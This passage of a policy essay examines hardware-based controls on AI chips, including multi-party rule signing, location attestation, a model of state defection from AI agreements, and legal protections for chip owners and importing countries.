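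1. Each of the three holds its own private signing key, and every chip holds the matching public keys.
2. A new set of rules needs all three signatures.
3. The rules expire after three months, and a chip without current rules stops working.
4. If the three can't agree on new rules, any two can extend the old ones.

No single state could then change the rules to add a secret surveillance feature or disable a rival's chips. But the fourth step has weaknesses. Two approvers could refuse to sign an extension until the third gave them something they wanted. Or, after all three had approved stricter rules, two could secretly extend the old ones and use them on some of their own chips. Chips could attest to which rules they were running, but a government might claim to have lost any that didn't attest. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". It is the same problem as in the diverted-chip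 example, except that the owner is a state.

Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in chips that enforce rules too effectively. If one state found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would remain restricted while its own would not. If the chips only reported, the rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable. This gives even security-minded governments a reason to leave owners the power to decline.

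### Objections that still apply

Critics of Palladium expected a tool built for one purpose to acquire others, and that concern applies strongly to AI chips. Foster's plan to follow location checks with operating licences is one example. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path on which companies first adopt hardware security to protect AI models, governments then require it for exports, and states finally use it to regulate AI worldwide. They offer this as a response to possible dangers on the scale of nuclear weapons, but a buyer could reasonably see it as a warning that the controls will be put to new uses.

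Flexibility makes the problem worse because a guarantee processor can start limiting what its owner computes after an update, whereas a chip that can only sign random numbers can't. Dalrymple's original plan would have restricted future rules so that nobody could make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible in early versions, because it requires a precise definition of a backdoor and flawless software to enforce it. I would therefore give more weight to a chip's technical limits than to its sponsors' present intentions.

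Vendors have also gained leverage since 2003. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's new restrictions include limits on which chips it exports and how many, and that these will change over time. A foreign cloud company that accepts Nvidia's tracking tool today can't know what else it will have to accept before it can order more chips.

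Fear of foreign control now affects sales as well as politics. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because both make overseas customers trust the company less. Compulsory tracking could push foreign governments towards Huawei, despite its weaker chips. If many buyers switched, the United States would be unable to locate their new chips.

### Objections that weaken when the owner is powerful

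Other arguments from the PC disputes are weaker when the owner is a large company or a state. Schoen and Stallman worried about people who would click "accept" because everyone around them had. A large cloud company can hire engineers to read the software and lawyers to negotiate the terms, and a government can refuse to sign a treaty. The argument for the freedom to alter one's own programs is also weaker if the attestation report contains no information about them.

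Schoen's comparison with the secret ballot suggests that an individual may be safer if she can't prove what she runs. Such proof may instead make two rival states safer, since each might be willing to limit its AI development but afraid that the other would cheat.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether such an agreement would last. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of W, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If breaking the agreement starts a race, it pays only when

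W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1

If W is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the state that breaks the agreement first needs more than a 74 per cent chance of winning to gain from doing so. Quick detection lowers its chance of winning. But if W is 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic and could make cheating look less attractive than it is. The model still shows why a state might give up the power to misreport if its rival did the same.

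### Small buyers, cloud customers and importing countries

Many of those affected have no such bargaining power. A university with 16 AI chips can't send engineers to audit a guarantee processor, and its business matters little to Nvidia. For cases like this, Petrie and colleagues suggest a "bill of rights", a baseline of permitted computing that no authority could take away. Under it, a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world could run anything, even without a licence. They warn that this would be very hard to build, because a mistake in the baseline would be difficult to correct later. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and would keep enforcement hardware out of personal devices.

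Cloud customers don't own the chips, so they don't hold the five powers. The attestation that protects them from a cloud operator could run on the same hardware that reports on the operator to a government. If the operator agrees to report how much computing each customer does, the customer may have no say. A guarantee processor that handles unencrypted data could also add a new way for that data to leak.

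Governments increasingly want to know who is renting AI chips. The Standard describes a Remote Access Security Act that would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign companies' use of rented American chips. A chip can't detect whether its user works for a front company, so the operator would have to collect identity documents. Customers would have to provide them even if the chip's own report were limited to one fact.

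An importing country such as Malaysia also depends on whoever runs the landmark servers, because the operator influences which locations count as allowed. If a chip stops working when it can't prove its location, the operator could disable it by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could hide their identity from landmarks and accept servers from several countries.

Cost shouldn't prevent this. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Malaysia could afford its own server, but the United States would have to agree to trust it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which an importing country would probably raise first.

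### Legal limits on use

Aarne and Petrie want states to use flexHEGs only against real threats to international security, and to write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. This resembles Bechtold's proposal to keep attestation accurate but restrict what verifiers do with it. His proposal may suit AI chips better than PCs. Any website might have demanded an attestation from a PC, but only a few governments and manufacturers would check AI chips, so a court or auditor would have fewer verifiers to watch.

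A useful law would specify what fact must be proved, who could see the reports and how long they could keep them, and would forbid any other use of the reports. It would also allow an owner who declined remote attestation to prove compliance through an inspection instead, and to appeal against a penalty. These limits need legal force, which the Trusted Computing Group's principles on coercion lacked.

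The main difficulty is that the government making the law may also be the verifier. Congress could remove the protections after a Malaysian company has bought its chips. Nvidia could promise in its sales contracts not to share more data than necessary, but a new American law might override that promise. Chips that had no way to send more than the necessary data would protect foreign owners better.

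The duty to report should also have an end date. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the United States wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this policy "may not exist for much longer". If the policy changed, the reporting software would still be on the chips and could be used for another purpose. One safeguard would be to let owners reject any update that adds restrictions, but Aarne and Petrie point out that owners could then also reject security fixes, including those that close a way to cheat.
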